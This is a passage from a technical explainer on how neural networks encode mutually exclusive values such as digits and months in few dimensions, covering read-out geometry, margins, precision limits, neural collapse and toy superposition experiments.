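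The theorem requires every wrong score to be below zero, but for a ReLU, a wrong score of exactly zero also works. Two dimensions can then hold four values, arranged as two antipodal pairs, but not five, even with separate reading directions. For each stored vector, some half-plane must contain it and none of the others, so the angles between that vector and its two neighbours must add up to at least 180°. Over all n vectors, these sums total at least 180° × n. The total is exactly 720°, because it counts each angle between neighbours twice, so n is at most 4.

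When strengths vary, a ReLU read-out in two dimensions can therefore separate at most four values, whether it is tied or has its own reading directions. In three dimensions, a tied ReLU read-out can separate at most six, while one with its own reading directions can separate any number.

### Choosing the largest score

When the read-out chooses the largest score and has no biases, value i wins if vᵢ·h is larger than vⱼ·h for every other j.

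Some activation gives value i the highest score if and only if vᵢ is a corner of the convex hull of the reading directions, treated as points. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. In a plane, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. If vᵢ isn't a corner, it is a weighted average of other points, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't be larger than all of them. If vᵢ is a corner, a straight line (or a flat surface, in more dimensions) separates it from all the other points, and an activation at right angles to this line, pointing towards vᵢ's side, gives value i the highest score.

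Two dimensions are therefore enough for any number of values, since all n points can be corners of a polygon. If the polygon is regular, a tied read-out also works, because among vectors of equal length, each has its largest dot product with itself. Changing the strength multiplies every score by the same amount, so the right value gets the highest score at any strength. In one dimension, the hull is a line segment, so only the two values at its ends can get the highest score.

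With biases, one dimension is enough. Let the network store the number i as a single activation x = i, and let the scores be

sᵢ = ix − i²/2

which is the same as x²/2 − (x − i)²/2. The first term is the same for every value, so the winner is the whole number nearest to x. At x = 7, the score for 7 is 24.5, while 6 and 8 both score 24. The same trick works in any number of dimensions. If each bias is minus half the squared length of the stored vector, a tied read-out picks the stored vector nearest to h, so any n different vectors will do. But the strength has to be right this time. At half strength, the number 7 becomes x = 3.5, and the read-out is tied between 3 and 4.

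### Values that can never win

Thomas Cover described this geometry in 1967, and researchers have rediscovered it several times since. David Demeter, Gregory Kimmel and Doug Downey drew attention to it in language modelling in *Stolen Probability* (2020). If a token's reading direction in the output layer lies inside the hull of the others, then for any text, at least one other token is at least as probable. They found the effect to be relatively common in small language models.

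In 2022, Grivas and colleagues tested 150 public models to see whether the problem also occurred in models people used. For each token, they looked for activations that would give it the highest score. Such activations must satisfy one inequality for each competing token, and linear programming, a standard method, can either find them or prove that none exist. Linear programming was slow, so they first ran a quick search, which settled most tokens, and used the exact method only for the rest.

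Thirteen of the models had tokens that could never get the highest score. All thirteen were translation models from the same collection, with 512 dimensions. The seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had no such tokens. Most of the unreachable tokens were stray characters or garbled fragments, and only two were stems of real words, so the effect on translations was probably negligible.

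The number of dimensions explains much of this. In two dimensions, most points in a random cloud lie inside its hull, but in many dimensions nearly all are corners. Grivas and colleagues calculated that an output layer with 10,000 random reading directions should have no unreachable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions. Language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they should easily keep ten digits or even 1,000 numbers reachable.

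### Rankings and uncertainty

A language model has to produce a probability for every token, so the order of the scores below the highest also matters. Even if every value can get the highest score, most rankings of the values may be impossible to produce.

Grivas and colleagues show that only 12 of the 24 rankings of four values can occur in two dimensions without biases. Two values swap order along the line through the origin where their scores are equal. Four values form six pairs, so six lines cut the plane into 12 sectors, each with one ranking. With biases, the lines no longer have to meet at one point, and the number of rankings that can occur rises to 18. Ten values have 3,628,800 rankings, and few of them can occur in a small number of dimensions.

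| Dimensions | Rankings of ten values, no biases | With biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 46 |
| 2 | 90 | 916 |
| 3 | 1,742 | 10,366 |
| 5 | 128,288 | 342,964 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |

These numbers don't depend on the exact reading directions unless some of the lines coincide, as many do in a regular polygon. If the ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle, the 45 pairs share only ten lines, which leaves 20 rankings. The order then depends only on distance around the circle. If the activations point near 3 but slightly towards 4, the ranking is 3, 4, 2, 5, 1, 6, 0, 7, 9, 8.

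The softmax gives higher probabilities to higher scores, so if a ranking of the scores can't occur, neither can any probability distribution with that order. This restricts how a model can express uncertainty. Suppose a text leaves open whether a digit is 3 or 8, with each equally likely. On the circle, 3 and 8 are opposite, so raising the score of one lowers the score of the other. Their scores are equal only when both are zero, and then either all ten digits are tied or some other digit scores higher than both.

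The one-dimensional code fails in a more misleading way. At x = 5.5, the digits 3 and 8 both score 12, but 5 and 6 score 15, so the most probable answers are two digits that the text has ruled out. Both codes can express uncertainty between 3 and 4, because these are neighbours.

The same problem can arise with words. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) discusses the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose output directions tend to form a parallelogram. In an exact parallelogram, the directions for "king" and "woman" add up to the same vector as those for "queen" and "man". Without biases, the scores must then satisfy

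s(king) + s(woman) = s(queen) + s(man)

so "king" and "woman" can't both score higher than "queen" and "man". The paper credits Haw-Shiuan Chang and Andrew McCallum with the general result from 2022, that a softmax layer can't produce some distributions with several peaks from a single vector of activations.

Four dimensions are enough to let any two values tie for the highest score. If the reading direction for the number k is (k, k², k³, k⁴), suitable activations can make the score of k equal to −(k − 3)²(k − 8)², apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. This is zero for 3 and 8 and negative for every other whole number. The same formula works with any other pair in place of 3 and 8, and scaling up the activations brings the pair's two probabilities as close to one half as desired.

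Controlling the whole distribution takes many more dimensions. Zhilin Yang and colleagues made the general argument in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), using a table of log-probabilities with a row for each context and a column for each word. If the table has high rank, a softmax layer with too few dimensions can't reproduce it.

For example, suppose a read-out should give the right digit a probability of 91% and each of the nine wrong digits 1%. The table of log-probabilities then has one number on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Adding a constant to all the scores in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can't reduce the table's rank below nine. The read-out therefore needs nine dimensions, which is also enough to make every ranking of ten values possible.

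If the ten digits lie on a circle in two dimensions, the right digit can still have a probability of 91%, but its two neighbours then get about 4.5% each and the other seven get almost nothing. This distribution may suit an estimate, where near misses are more likely than large errors, but it is a poor fit for a half-remembered telephone number, where a digit recalled as 3 is as likely to have been an 8 as a 4.

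### The limits for each read-out

The table gives the number of values each read-out can separate when one value is present at a time and the network stores and compares activations exactly. The first row shows the linear map for comparison.

| Read-out | Strength | Most values in m dimensions | Dimensions for 10 values | Dimensions for 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map with a constant | always 1 | m + 1 | 9 | 999 |
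| Tied ReLU, all overlaps negative | any | m + 1 | 9 | 999 |
| Tied ReLU | any | 2m | 5 | 500 |
| Tied ReLU with a bias | always 1 | no limit from m = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU with separate reading directions | any | no limit from m = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest score | any | no limit from m = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Largest score with biases | always 1 | no limit from m = 1 | 1 | 1 |

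## How margin, noise and precision set the dimensions needed

With exact arithmetic, two or three dimensions are enough for any number of values. Real networks need more, because values packed closely on a circle get almost equal scores, and a small error can then change the answer.

Suppose all storage directions have length |w| and all reading directions have length |v|. With n values evenly spaced around the circle, the right value then outscores its two neighbours by

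|w||v| (1 − cos(2π/n)) ≈ |w||v| × 2π²/n²

so ten times as many values make the gap about a hundred times smaller.

With a gap of 5, a softmax gives the right value a probability of about 98.7%. On a circle, the product of lengths |w||v| needed for this gap is about 26 for ten values, 2,500 for 100 and 253,000 for 1,000.

Training usually discourages such long vectors by penalising large weights. Most language models also rescale a token's vector to a fixed length before each layer processes it, so one very long component would shrink everything else in the vector. For comparison, SigLIP2, a Google DeepMind model that matches images with captions, keeps its vectors at length 1 and multiplies their dot products by a trained factor. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) reports a factor of about 118 for one version. On a circle, a factor of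 118 gives a gap of 5 for at most 21 values.

Limited precision can also make the right value tie with its neighbours. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 131,072 and 262,144, it contains only the multiples of 1,024. With 1,000 values and a gap of 5, the right value scores 253,303 and its neighbours score 253,298. Both scores round to 252,928, as do the scores of all the values within 13 places of the right one. Calculating the scores in a 32-bit format avoids this tie but doesn't remove errors already in the activations.

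### More dimensions, shorter vectors

In more dimensions, the same number of directions can be much further apart. Let μ be the largest cosine between any two of them. If every direction has length r and the read-out is tied, the right value scores r² and no wrong value scores more than μr². A tied ReLU with a bias needs a difference of at least 1 between these scores, so the smallest possible squared length and its bias are

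r² = 1/(1 − μ)

b = −μ/(1 − μ)

For the circle, μ is cos(2π/n), which gives the radius and bias of the earlier construction.

A rough packing argument shows how μ depends on the number of dimensions. Directions of length 1 end on a sphere whose surface has m − 1 dimensions. To keep an angle θ between neighbours, each direction needs a patch about θ wide, with an area proportional to θ^(m−1). All n patches have to fit on the sphere, so θ shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(m−1)). For small angles, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so 1 − μ shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(m−1)). The exponent of n is −2 in two dimensions, −1 in three and only −1/6 in thirteen.

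The table shows what this means for 1,000 values.

| Dimensions | Arrangement | Smallest angle | Squared length needed | Product of lengths for a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Circle | 0.36° | 50,700 | 253,000 |
| 3 | Near-hexagonal packing on a sphere | about 7° | about 140 | about 700 |
| 13 | Best known packing | 60° | 2 | 10 |
| 500 | Antipodal pairs | 90° | 1 | 5 |
| 999 | Simplex | 90.06° | 0.999 | 5 |

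The figures for 13 dimensions come from the kissing problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size. The directions from the centre to the touching balls are all at least 60° apart. Mathematicians know an arrangement of 1,154 balls in 13 dimensions and have proved that no more than 868 fit in 11. Fitting 1,000 directions at least 60° apart therefore takes 12 or 13 dimensions.

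Going from 2 to 13 dimensions cuts the required product of lengths by a factor of about 25,000, while going from 13 to 500 only halves it. Ten digits need even fewer dimensions. The twelve corners of an icosahedron, in three dimensions, are at least 63° apart, so ten of them can hold the digits with a squared length of 1.8, compared with 5.2 on a circle.

### How much noise the codes tolerate

Whether longer vectors can make up for having fewer dimensions depends on the kind of noise. The squared distance between the two nearest stored vectors is 2r²(1 − μ). Setting r² to 1/(1 − μ) makes this 2, so the nearest vectors are 1.41 apart in every row of the table, as one-hot vectors are. The circle then withstands noise of a fixed size as well as the 500-dimensional code does, and its only drawback is that its vectors must be longer.

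But rounding errors grow with the numbers being rounded, and a network may also limit the length of its vectors. In both cases the angles between vectors matter, so it makes sense to compare codes with all vectors at length 1.

For example, suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each activation and choose the value with the largest score. The read-out is wrong when the noise moves the vector more than halfway towards another stored vector. For 1,000 values on a circle of radius 1, halfway is only 0.003 away, and σ must be below about 0.0012 to keep errors under 1%. In the 13-dimensional arrangement, halfway is 0.5 away, so even allowing for 999 possible wrong answers, σ can be about 0.117, roughly a hundred times as large. In a real network, other features in the same activations can also act as noise, so this tolerance matters even when the arithmetic is precise.

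The margin γ measures the same safety for a read-out that compares each score with a threshold τ. The right score must be at least τ + γ and every wrong score at most τ − γ, so the gap between them is at least 2γ. Bangachev and colleagues note that directions of length 1 with largest cosine μ have a margin of

γ = (1 − μ)/2

if the threshold lies halfway between 1 and μ. A disturbance shorter than γ can't push a score across the threshold, because a reading direction of length 1 changes the score by at most the length of the disturbance.

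The circle is even more fragile if the read-out uses a threshold. With 1,000 values, the margin is about 0.00001, so the read-out misses the right value if the strength falls by more than 0.001%. Choosing the value with the largest score instead avoids this problem.

### Counting distinguishable activations

Shi and colleagues give a limit that doesn't depend on the read-out. Suppose every activation lies between −R and R, and two settings of it are distinguishable only if they differ by at least δ. One activation then has at most 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable settings, and m activations have at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m combinations. To represent n different values, a network needs

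log₂ n ≤ m log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

With R = 1 and δ = 0.25, each activation has nine settings. Three activations have 729 combinations and four have 6,561, so 1,000 values need four dimensions.

The calculation assumes that any combination of settings can stand for a value, and that the read-out can tell all the combinations apart. Adding a bias to each score and choosing the largest can do this, because it picks the nearest stored vector. Neighbouring points on the grid are δ = 0.25 apart, which gives a score gap of δ²/2, or about 0.03. Multiplying all the scores by 160 would raise the gap to 5. A separate ReLU for each value can't read the whole grid, because it can isolate only corners of the convex hull, and a four-dimensional grid has 16 corners.

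In this calculation, high enough precision can reduce the number of dimensions needed to one. With δ = 0.002, a single activation has 1,001 settings, enough to represent all 1,000 values if errors stay below 0.001.

### A lower limit from the margin

A network may need a clear gap between scores as well as distinguishable activations. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) derives how many dimensions such a gap requires. The paper's argument is about search systems, but it applies here if we treat queries as stored vectors and documents as reading directions, with one relevant document per query.

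All vectors have length 1, and the right score must exceed every other score by at least 2γ. For any two values i and j, this means

wᵢ·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ

wⱼ·(vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ

Adding the two lines gives

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ

Because vᵢ and vⱼ have length 1, vᵢ − vⱼ has length at most 2. The stored vectors wᵢ and wⱼ must therefore be at least 2γ apart.

Now put a ball of radius γ around every stored vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in m dimensions grows with the mth power of the radius, so nγ^m is at most (1 + γ)^m. Taking logarithms gives

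m ≥ log n / log(1 + 1/γ)

For 1,000 values and γ = ¼, this lower bound is 4.3, so the network needs at least five dimensions. At γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues describe as a roughly standard margin for search models, it needs at least three.

The true requirement is higher, because the proof allows every pair of reading directions to be opposite, which is impossible for more than two values. If the read-out is tied, vᵢ − vⱼ equals wᵢ − wⱼ, so the squared distance must be at least 4γ. The same volume argument then gives at least seven dimensions for γ = ¼. Balls also leave gaps when packed, and using the kissing problem to account for these gaps raises the requirement to 12 or 13 dimensions.

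| Requirement | 10 values | 100 values | 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine settings per activation, any read-out | at least 2 | at least 3 | at least 4 |
| Margin ¼, separate reading directions | at least 2 | at least 3 | at least 5 |
| Margin ¼, tied read-out | 3 | 7 | 12 or 13 |
| Margin ½, tied read-out | 5 | 50 | 500 |

The last three rows assume vectors of length 1. The last row is much higher because a margin of ½ rules out any positive overlap, so m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions. Halving the margin to ¼ reduces the dimensions needed for 1,000 values from 500 to about a dozen.

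### Why the cost grows only logarithmically

No arrangement, with tied or separate reading directions, can do much better than a margin of ½. In their 2025 paper, Bangachev and colleagues derive two limits that hold in any number of dimensions:

γ + τ ≤ 1

(3 − 4/n)γ ≤ 1 + τ

The first inequality holds because two vectors of length 1 can't have a dot product above 1. The second comes from comparing the average right score with the average wrong score. Adding the two inequalities gives γ ≤ n/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.5005 for 1,000 values. The simplex achieves this bound.

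If the threshold must be zero, the second limit gives n/(3n − 4), or about ⅓ for large n. The loss comes from replacing the threshold with an extra dimension, which uses up part of each vector's fixed length.

Bangachev and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for any chosen ε, on the order of log n/γ*² dimensions are enough for a margin of (1 − ε)γ*, where γ* is the best margin achievable in any number of dimensions. The constant factor depends on ε. They start with vectors that reach γ* in as many dimensions as necessary, and then compress them.

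For a given value i, the proof uses the set containing its reading direction vᵢ and the reversed reading directions −vⱼ of all the other values. If a unit-length activation vector represents value i with margin γ and threshold zero, its dot product with each vector in this set is at least γ, and so is its dot product with any weighted average of them. Every such average must therefore have length at least γ. Conversely, if every weighted average has length at least γ, the shortest one points in a direction that works as the activation vector. So preserving the lengths of these averages is enough to preserve the margin.

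A lemma of Bernard Maurey allows the infinitely many weighted averages to be approximated by a finite list. Every weighted average lies within 1/√T of a plain average of T vectors from the set, with repeats allowed. There are at most (2n)^T such plain averages, and the T needed for a given accuracy depends on ε and γ*, but not on n. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection to a dimension of order log M can nearly preserve the lengths of M vectors. Setting M = (2n)^T gives a dimension of order T log(2n), which grows only with log n.

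This theorem describes how the number of dimensions needed grows with n, but it isn't a practical guide to how many are needed when n is small. With the constants in the proof, keeping half the best margin for 1,000 values would take more than 100,000 dimensions, although 1,000 are enough to give every value its own axis.

When only one value is present, a simpler argument gives usable numbers. It sets each entry of each direction to +1/√m or −1/√m at random. By a standard inequality, the probability that two such directions have a cosine of at least μ is at most exp(−mμ²/2). A set of 1,000 directions has 499,500 pairs. With μ = ½ and m = 105, the expected number of pairs that are too close is below one, so at least one choice of signs has no such pairs. Random signs can therefore achieve a margin of ¼ in 105 dimensions, about eight times the smallest number known to suffice. Doubling the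 number of values adds only about 11 dimensions.

The reduction in dimensions is greater when n is very large. A million values need 500,000 dimensions for a margin of ½, but vectors of random signs achieve a margin of 0.45 in about 5,400.

The 2025 paper gives upper and lower limits on how fast the number of values can grow at a fixed margin. For γ = ¼ and a threshold of ¾, each added dimension multiplies the number of values by a factor between 1.15 and 1.41 when m is large. These factors are poor guides to small codes, since 1.41 to the 13th power is only about 90, far below the 1,154 directions that fit in 13 dimensions.

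Bangachev and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed margin for three dimensions. They use the earlier parabola code, but space the n numbers evenly between −1 and 1 and let each number's score change sign halfway to its neighbours. After scaling all vectors to length 1, the margin is at least

1/(2^(1/4) × 4n²)

or about 0.21/n². For 1,000 values, this is roughly two ten-millionths. It is a guarantee for one particular construction, and a spherical packing with a nonzero threshold does far better in three dimensions, with a margin of about 0.004.

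A larger margin lets a network store its vectors less precisely. If every stored vector and reading direction moves by at most γ/4, each score changes by at most γ/2, so at least half the margin remains. In m dimensions, a fixed list of at most (1 + 8/γ)^m vectors is enough to round every vector this accurately. Specifying a vector from the list takes about five bits per dimension when γ = ¼, but about 25 bits per dimension for the three-dimensional construction, whose margin is much smaller.

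### Whether training finds these codes

Training reduces a loss rather than maximising the margin γ directly, and a small margin can still give a loss near zero if the scores are large enough. When a network multiplies its scores by t, the sigmoid loss, which treats each score as a separate yes-or-no question, falls roughly as exp(−tγ). With a huge t, even 1,000 values on a circle can have a loss close to zero. A larger margin needs a smaller t, so training favours well-separated codes if it limits the size of the scores.

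In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described a pattern called neural collapse in trained image classifiers. In the last layer, examples of the same class end up with nearly the same activations, and the class averages form a simplex, which needs at least n − 1 dimensions for n classes. The reading directions line up with these averages, so the read-out becomes tied.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, extended the idea beyond this number of classes. They fixed all vectors at length 1 and divided the scores by a temperature, so a low temperature has the same effect as a large t. As the temperature approaches zero, the smallest score gap determines the loss, and the best solution makes that gap as large as possible.

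The resulting reading directions form a softmax code, which maximises the smallest distance between any direction and the convex hull of the others. The further a direction lies outside this hull, the larger the margin by which its value can outscore the others. In two dimensions, the best code is a regular polygon. In m dimensions, the best code for up to m + 1 values is a simplex. For m + 2 to 2m values, the best distance is exactly 1, which antipodal pairs achieve.

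For larger n, Jiang and colleagues give these limits on the best distance ρ:

½ [√π Γ((m+1)/2) / (n Γ(m/2+1))]^(2/(m−1)) ≤ ρ ≤ 2 [2√π Γ((m+1)/2) / (n Γ(m/2))]^(1/(m−1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The lower limit shrinks as n^(−2/(m−1)), as in the packing estimate, but the upper limit shrinks more slowly, as n^(−1/(m−1)). For 100 classes in ten dimensions, the limits are 0.17 and 1.50. Other results narrow this range. With 20 classes, the distance is at most 1, and adding classes can't increase it. Ten dimensions can hold 500 directions that are all at least 60° apart, so the best distance for 100 classes is at least 0.5.

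To see whether training finds such a code, researchers trained the image-recognition network ResNet18 on 100 kinds of images, with only ten dimensions in its last layer. At low temperatures, examples of the same class collapsed together, the reading directions lined up with the class averages, and the smallest distance approached the best value the researchers could calculate. Low temperatures were also necessary for high test accuracy. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell slowly as the number of dimensions decreased, closely following the best possible distance.

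These experiments constrained all vectors to length 1. When Jiang and colleagues instead used the more common penalty on large weights, the vectors had unequal lengths and uneven spacing with many classes. Their proof that the read-out becomes tied covers only two dimensions or at most m + 1 classes. For other cases, they conjecture that a softmax code is the same as the arrangement that maximizes the smallest angle between any two vectors.

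Models trained on less orderly data have much smaller margins. Bangachev and colleagues measured the margins of eight SigLIP models, the predecessors of SigLIP2, in matching ImageNet images with text. The models had 768 to 1,152 dimensions, and their margins were only 0.010 to 0.014, even after the worst 5% of right and wrong pairs were discarded. The number of dimensions can't explain margins this small, since random directions would give far larger ones. The researchers note that training stops short of zero loss because of limited computation and mislabelled data. Models with more dimensions generally had larger margins, but some of them were also larger in other ways.

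The choice of loss may matter too. InfoNCE, a softmax loss common in search models, compares each stored vector's scores only with one another. If each stored vector has one right answer, each can therefore have its own threshold, while the sigmoid loss uses one threshold for all of them. In their 2026 experiments, Bangachev and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss reached a positive margin in far fewer dimensions than InfoNCE. But every stored vector in those experiments had two or three right answers, and InfoNCE can then penalise a code that separates them from the wrong ones but gives them unequal scores. This can't happen with a single right answer, so the experiments are weak evidence about which loss would pack digits better.

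Training also has to assign a direction to each value. Jiang and colleagues trained a network on cars, trucks, cats and dogs with only two dimensions in its last layer, where the best code is four directions spaced 90 degrees apart. In all five runs, cats and dogs got adjacent directions. When the researchers fixed the directions so that cats and dogs were opposite, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two arrangements that kept them adjacent.

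## What toy models learn from anticorrelated features

In a toy model, experimenters decide which features occur together, so they can test whether training finds the arrangements that geometry allows and whether mutual exclusion causes them. Anticorrelated features either never occur together, like the values of a digit, or do so less often than chance. Some well-known ordered shapes, such as the circle of months, come from data in which neighbouring features often occur together.

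### Exclusive pairs in a plane

Elhage and colleagues grouped features into mutually exclusive sets. On each input, all the features of a set were absent with probability S. Otherwise one randomly chosen member was present, at a strength between 0 and 1. Features from different sets could occur together. They trained the standard toy model, with two dimensions, on two sets of two features. The model represented the members of each set in opposite directions and placed the two sets at right angles to each other.

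Giving the two members of each set opposite directions is an exact solution. When strengths vary, a tied ReLU read-out recovers every feature exactly only if no two directions have a positive overlap, which limits a plane to four directions. Four features fit as two antipodal pairs, which can be chosen in three ways. All three would work if only one feature were ever present, but the two sets are independent, so partners from different sets would sometimes be present together and cancel. This would happen on (1 − S)²/2 of inputs, or 0.5% at S = 0.9. Pairing members of the same set avoids the problem, and training produced that pairing.

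The loss also shows why rarity matters less for exclusive features. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of features present, with Lₖ as the loss on inputs that contain k of them. For n independent features, all the terms from L₀ to Lₙ contribute. For a single exclusive set, only two remain:

L = S L₀ + (1 − S) L₁

L₀ penalises only positive biases, so among solutions without them, the best arrangement is the same whether the features are rare or common. Negative overlaps add nothing to L₁, because the ReLU sets the resulting scores to zero.

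Correlated features produced the opposite pattern. When the two features in a pair were always present or absent together, training put them at right angles. Three such pairs can't all have right angles in a plane, so there the features in each pair lay side by side. If the network had room for only one direction per pair, it stored the sum of the two features and lost their difference.

These experiments are small, and Elhage and colleagues warn that training in two dimensions is much harder than in three. They had to fit each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. In a related test with five independent features, when one feature was made about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs that left out the rarer feature. Gradient descent, the standard training method, often got stuck in the worse arrangement. The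 selected pictures therefore show good solutions, but not how often training reaches them.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained 1,200 small autoencoders and checked how often two chosen features, A and B, ended up nearly opposite, with a cosine below −0.9. They varied a setting in the data that made A and B occur together less often. A and B were nearly opposite in 5.4% of the networks with the setting at zero, 25.4% at a quarter of its maximum, and 48.3% at its maximum. For comparison, if 16 features (the number in the paper's basic model) formed pairs at random, A and B would be partners 6.7% of the time.

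Anticorrelation makes opposite directions much more common, but about half the networks did something else even at the maximum. The experiment also varied the number of dimensions and the rarity of the features, which affect how much the features must share dimensions. The anticorrelation setting also changed how often A and B occurred, so part of the increase may not be due to anticorrelation.

When an exclusive set is too large for its dimensions, a tied read-out can't recover every feature exactly. In Huang and Hahn's experiment, each group of twenty features shared five dimensions, which is enough for only ten. Some positive overlap between features was therefore unavoidable, which helps to explain why the network lost about 6% of the variance.

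Sparse autoencoders usually allow only non-negative feature strengths, so they need two directions to recover an antipodal pair of features. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a version that allows both signs. On toy data with strictly exclusive pairs, this version needs only one direction per pair, because the sign identifies which feature is present.

### Overlap still matters under exclusion

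*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines "effective interference" so that it is zero for features that never occur together. For on-or-off features with directions of length 1, it is the cosine between the two directions multiplied by the probability that both features are present. Any two values of a digit therefore have zero effective interference, whatever the angle between their directions.

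But if the directions for 3 and 7 were identical, no read-out could tell the digits apart. The measure includes simultaneous interference but not alternating interference, the only kind that exclusive features cause. Training in the standard toy model does respond to alternating interference, because the loss penalizes false signals in the outputs of absent features.

If the loss counts the error in only one feature's output per input, a network can appear to store far more features than it does. The forum post *Alternative Models of Superposition* describes a toy model with 100 features and no ReLU. Each input contains one target feature, at a strength between 0 and 1. Each other feature is present with an adjustable probability, at a strength of at most 0.1. The loss includes only the error in the target's output. If the other features are never present and the read-out uses the same directions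 as the encoding, that output is |wᵢ|² times the target's strength, where wᵢ is the target's direction. The loss is then zero whenever every direction has length 1, even if all 100 directions are the same. In this limiting case, zero loss is no evidence that the network can separate the features.

### Memorised examples as polygons

Training examples are also mutually exclusive, because a network processes each one separately. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) used the standard toy model in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* to study training on only a few examples. Their data had 10,000 features, each absent with probability 0.999, so a typical example contained about ten. They scaled every example to length 1 and trained networks with two dimensions on T examples.

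When the training set was small, the directions of the individual features looked disordered, but the stored vectors of the T training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The researchers describe these networks as treating each example as a feature.

The earlier code for the twelve months explains how this can work. Suppose that no two training examples share a feature, which is nearly true of such sparse data. Let p₁ to p_T be the corners of a polygon with radius r, and let x₁ to x_T be the examples. The matrix

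W = p₁x₁ᵀ + … + p_T x_Tᵀ

then stores example k at corner pₖ. If a feature has strength x in its own example, its score is r²x when that example is the input, and at most r² cos(2π/T) x when another one is. A bias of −r² cos(2π/T) x removes all the wrong scores. With r² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/T)), the right output is exactly x. Each feature has a fixed strength in its one example, so a fixed bias works, as it does for on-or-off features.

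Henighan and colleagues note that, with infinite precision, the network can memorise any number of examples in this way if they are at right angles to one another and have length 1. They also measured the share of the space that each example takes up:

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the stored vector of example i, and ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1. An example with a dimension to itself has a value of 1, and one in an antipodal pair has a value of ½. When T examples form a regular polygon, each has a value of 2/T, and the networks trained on few examples matched this value.

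An exact polygon needs longer vectors as the number of examples grows, with a radius of 1.2 for 5 examples, 6.8 for 30 and 22.5 for 100. Training included a mild penalty on large weights. In the trained networks, the lengths of the stored vectors peaked at around 30 examples and then fell rapidly, so the networks probably didn't store much larger training sets exactly.

With thousands of examples, the networks stopped memorising. They stored five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. At intermediate dataset sizes, the arrangement was messy, and the error on new data rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

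Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the main result, looked into what controls the switch. He found that it depended on how often features occurred. The networks began to store features once each had appeared about ten times in the training data, though this pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions. Changing the penalty on large weights made no apparent difference, whereas a stronger penalty should have made the switch happen sooner if the cause was that the plane ran out of room for examples.

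Gurnee and colleagues were thinking of these memorising networks when they compared features of varying strength with on-or-off examples. Of the toy models here, these networks are the closest match to a digit, since exactly one item is present at a time, always at the same strength. But the training conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers made 50,000 updates, each using the whole training set, and in some experiments they trained from several random starting points and kept the best result. They found training much less sensitive to such choices with more than three dimensions.

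### Neighbours that occur together

Prieto and colleagues trained toy models on 12 on-or-off features arranged in a cycle, like the months. For each input, they picked a position on the cycle, added a little random noise, and then switched each feature on or off independently. Features closer to the chosen position were more likely to be on.

With the paper's default settings, and ignoring the blur, the feature at the chosen position is present 95% of the time. Each of its immediate neighbours is present 91% of the time, each of the next ones 62%, and the feature on the opposite side less than 0.1%. An average input contains about 4.3 of the 12 features, so these data are far from one-hot, although other settings could make them nearly so.

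The arrangement depended on the number of dimensions. With fewer than six, the ReLU network placed the features in order around a circle, much as a linear network did. With six to ten, it placed them in antipodal pairs. With twelve, it gave each feature its own axis, and the weights no longer showed the cyclic order.

The change at six dimensions fits the limit of 2m directions without positive overlap in m dimensions, since 12 features need at least six dimensions to form antipodal pairs. Features on opposite sides of the cycle suit this pairing because they occur together on only about 0.5% of inputs, compared with 13% for independent features of the same frequency. This part of the result agrees with the experiments on exclusive pairs, although the opposite features here are strongly anticorrelated rather than fully exclusive.

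The circle instead arises because a linear network with two dimensions does best by spacing the 12 directions evenly around it, each with a squared length of 1/6. The network's bias supplies the average strength of a feature, about 0.36 in these data. The table gives the resulting outputs for two inputs, using month names for the 12 features.

| Months from January | Output if only January is present | Output if November to March are all present |
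|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.21 | −0.18 |
| 6 | 0.19 | −0.26 |

When five neighbouring months are present, the network reads them fairly well, because each month's signal adds to the scores of the others. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. The same overlap causes errors when only one month can be present. With January alone, the output for January is 0.52, but December and February, which are absent, both get 0.50.

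Data in which the values are mutually exclusive also contain no information about their order. If the values are equally common, every pair has the same covariance. A network could still place the months of the year on a circle, but it would be no more likely to put January next to February than next to August.

### Months and Roman numerals in text

The same mechanism appears in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained to record which of 10,000 common words occurred in a block of Wikipedia text. When they plotted the two main components of the twelve months' directions in a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order. Plotting the months' occurrences in the text itself also produced a circle.

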